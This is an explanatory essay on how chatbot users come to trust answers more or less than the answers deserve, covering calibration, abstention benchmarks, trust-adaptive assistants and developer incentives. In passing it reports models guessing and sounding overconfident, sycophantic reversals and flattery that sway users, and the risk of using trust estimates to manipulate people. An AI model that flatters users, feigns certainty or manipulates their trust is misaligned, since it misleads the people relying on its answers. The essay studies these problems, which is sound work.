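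Companies have a similar incentive to remove features that discourage use. O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, reports that AI companies have been dropping disclaimers from medical answers. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people use AI, told O'Donnell that removing the disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and use the tools more. If warnings do little to make people check, removing them may not cause many more people to accept wrong answers to the questions they already ask. But it could lead people to ask more medical questions, and so to act on more wrong answers.

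## Model behaviours meant to make reliance fit reliability

Users can ignore warnings or switch off features that slow them down, but they still read the answer, so developers can also try to change what the model writes. The model could state how likely an answer is to be wrong, decline to answer when that chance is too high, correct its own mistakes, or flatter the user less. Doubts, refusals and corrections help only if they are more frequent when the model is wrong than when it is right.

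### Stated uncertainty

The office worker's chatbot is right 98% of the time on four fifths of her questions and 58% of the time on the rest. Because it is right 90% of the time overall, she checks nothing and acts on ten wrong answers in every 100. If every answer ended with "I am 90% sure", that figure would be correct on average but would give her no reason to check one answer rather than another. If the chatbot instead gave 98% for the easier questions and 58% for the harder ones, she would check only the harder ones. She would then act on about four wrong answers in 100 and gain another 2.5 minutes per question on average.

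Confidence figures are therefore most useful if they are correct on average and differ between right and wrong answers. The Brier score measures both. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The chatbot that always states 90% would average 0.09, and the one that distinguishes the two kinds of question would average about 0.064.

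*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested how well 15 models' stated confidence matched their results on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states a matching confidence. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always. Developers have released stronger models since, so the ranking is probably out of date, but the results show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee reliable stated confidence.

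*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If the office worker's chatbot stated 90% confidence in its answers to the harder questions, she would expect a check to save 4.2 minutes. Since a check takes five, she would skip it, but it would actually save nearly 18.

### What people infer from the wording

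Most chatbot answers don't include a confidence percentage, so people judge confidence from the wording. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, and warned that this leads people to rely too much on wrong answers. People also tend to read a statement as confident when its wording expresses neither doubt nor certainty.

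In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had about 400 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

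A model may have better information about its chance of error than its wording conveys. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this difference with 301 people and three models from OpenAI and Google in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants saw only the question and the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

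People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations of three different lengths, opening with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates of its accuracy came closer to that confidence, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

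This is good evidence that a change in wording can convey useful information, but the experiment's conditions made overconfidence easy to find. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A person who assumed that a chatbot is usually right would have been too trusting here, but might not be with ordinary questions. Participants also did not have to decide whether an answer was worth checking, so the experiment measured their beliefs about the answers, not whether they would check them.

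Training can make models sound more certain. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, and reward models tend to score certainty above accuracy. The paper suggests that researchers try rewards that account for unwarranted certainty.

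Hedging every answer would not solve the problem. Even if the office worker's chatbot hedged only 80 answers in 100, including nine of the ten wrong ones, a hedged answer would be wrong only about 11% of the time. Checking one would take her five minutes and save her 4.7 on average, so she would be right to ignore the hedges, much as operators learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

### Declining to answer

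A model can also decline to answer when it is too likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. Unlike a stated doubt, abstention protects even a user who never checks answers. By the earlier break-even formula, an answer the office worker won't check is worth giving only if it is more than 67% likely to be right, or about 95% if a wrong answer would lose her 600 minutes. So the same answer may be worth giving to one user but not another, and the model often has no information about how much harm a mistake would do.

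Many tests reward guessing. If a test gives a point for a right answer and takes nothing off for a wrong one, any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argued that this gives developers a reason to train models to attempt every question. Its own test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. A guess with probability *p* of being right changes the net score by *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is more than one half.

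The company also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. It shows how often the model guessed when it could have declined.

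In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The table compares these rates with the share of all questions each model got wrong.

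| Model | Guessing rate | Right answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 65% to 79% | 12% to 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published ones. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, did not answer 42% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of that group, or about 5% of all the questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) and a guessing rate of 50%, so it must have answered about 65% of the questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so its accuracy should be between those of the two Claude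 models.

Which model is better for a user depends on how much harm an error does. If the office worker asked questions like these, never checked the answers and went without one whenever the model declined to answer, the more knowledgeable model, Claude Fable 5.2, would save her about 16 minutes per question in her ordinary work, where a wrong answer loses her 60 minutes. The more cautious Gemini 4 Argon would save her about 13. If each wrong answer lost her 600 minutes, she would lose about 48 minutes per question with Claude Fable 5.2 and still save about two with Gemini 4 Argon.

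These figures overstate how often models are wrong in everyday use, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for models. The guessing rate can also rise as a model improves. If a model gives ten wrong answers and declines 40 questions, its rate is 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, its rate rises to 33%, even though it still gives ten wrong answers. Wrong answers are also not always guesses in the ordinary sense, since a model can assign a high probability to something false.

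Developers can reduce guessing quickly. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92%, and was slightly more accurate. Settings can also matter. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium effort. None of these tests involved users, however. Someone whose chatbot declines a question might look up the answer or ask another chatbot that is more likely to guess.

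### Adapting to the user's trust

One user may trust an answer too much while another trusts the same answer too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested an assistant that responds to this by changing what it adds to its advice. People with at least an undergraduate degree answered science questions, and doctors made diagnoses from descriptions of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and could then change their own answer. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

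Most of the experiments used a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, or 64% in an overconfident version. Trust on one problem was a good predictor of reliance on the next. Doctors who initially disagreed with the AI accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

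The adaptive assistant gave reasons for its answer when the user's last trust rating was 4 or below, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when the rating was 9 or 10. Supporting reasons reduced underreliance at low trust by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and opposing reasons reduced overreliance at high trust by 10% to 23%. In both cases the combined rate of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections also fell, so people hadn't just become more trusting or more suspicious overall.

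Explanations on every problem were less useful, and always giving supporting reasons made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Forcing a ten-second pause when trust was high reduced overreliance. When trust was low, the researchers showed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, although the AI was doing no extra reasoning. This did not help.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions. Thirty people used an ordinary version and thirty used an adaptive one. The table covers problems where people at first disagreed with the model.

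| Measure | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These improvements are large, but the groups were small. The assistant's behaviour on one problem could also affect trust on the next, so the two groups may have been compared on different "low trust" problems. In the experiments on supporting reasons, people had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision, so some of the benefit may have come from the delay.

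A commercial chatbot would have trouble doing the same because it has no trust ratings. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of each session, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. On new sessions, the estimates had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.51 with people's ratings. They were also poor at detecting low-trust moments, with F1 scores no higher than 0.5. A method would get that score if it found half of those moments and half of its alerts were false. Even these estimates depended on knowing which answers were right, and a chatbot usually can't know that.

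High trust isn't always a mistake either. If an assistant is right 99% of the time, a user who rates it 10 out of 10 needs no list of reasons to doubt it. Srinivasan and Thomason accept that it would be better to respond to the difference between a user's trust and the AI's reliability. They also warn that developers could use estimates of trust to manipulate people. For example, a company could reassure a user just when she was losing faith in its chatbot, whether or not the chatbot was reliable.

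### Admitting mistakes

An admission of error can help a user if the model finds the mistake before she does, because she doesn't have to find it herself. It can also help if the model identifies what went wrong, because she can then look for the same problem elsewhere. If the model writes "The 2019 sales figure was wrong, so the growth rate I calculated from it is wrong too", she knows to correct the growth rate as well, which she couldn't learn from "I apologise for the confusion".

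Either message could make the office worker trust the chatbot more than she should. In the soldier-spotting experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who learned why an aid might err relied on it more, even when the extra reliance wasn't warranted. Reich and colleagues found that people were less averse to an algorithm after hearing that it could learn. A chatbot that promises to do better next time may therefore regain its user's trust, but a promise made in one conversation usually doesn't change the model that answers in the next. Once an error has lowered her estimate of the chatbot's reliability, she has no reason to raise it until she sees more correct answers or learns that the developer has fixed the fault.

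Admissions of error are also of little use if the model makes them whenever someone objects. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and, when asked "Are you sure?", withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, it would withdraw 6 wrong ones and 36 right ones, so a user who rejected every withdrawn answer would be rejecting a right one 86% of the time.

### Flattery

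Giving way to every objection is one form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of accuracy. Flattery could also directly lead people to accept wrong answers, because someone just told that her question was brilliant may be less inclined to argue. Jones and colleagues examined the conversations in their experiments with persuasive advisers and found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

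That doesn't prove flattery caused people to agree, because the advisers chose when to flatter and may have done so more when a person was already starting to agree. A stronger test would add flattery to randomly chosen conversations and keep the answer and the argument the same.

Training models to flatter less is still reasonable. Praise for the user doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, so removing it can't make checking harder. Warning people about flattery instead seems to do little, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with their banner. Other friendly behaviours may need similar care. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that expressions of empathy and social pleasantries can lead people to think a system is more competent.

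### What developers stand to gain

Developers who make a model more cautious risk losing users to a rival whose model sounds surer or answers more questions. On the AA-Omniscience test, Gemini 4 Argon gave a full and correct answer to fewer than half of the questions. Users who never find out which answers are wrong will notice a cautious model's refusals but not a bolder model's errors, so they may prefer the bolder model even if it does them more harm. Companies that earn money from use, through fees or advertising, have a reason to satisfy that preference.

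Public rankings can strengthen or weaken this incentive. The overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) uses to rank models gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not guessing. A developer can therefore raise its model's score by making it decline more often instead of guessing, but an equal improvement in accuracy raises the score twice as much.

Companies also want to advertise low error rates, and can choose how to measure them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% within hours. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis gave the same model a rate of about 50%. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis were evidently measuring different things, so a customer who saw only one company's figure could badly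 misjudge how often to check the model's answers.
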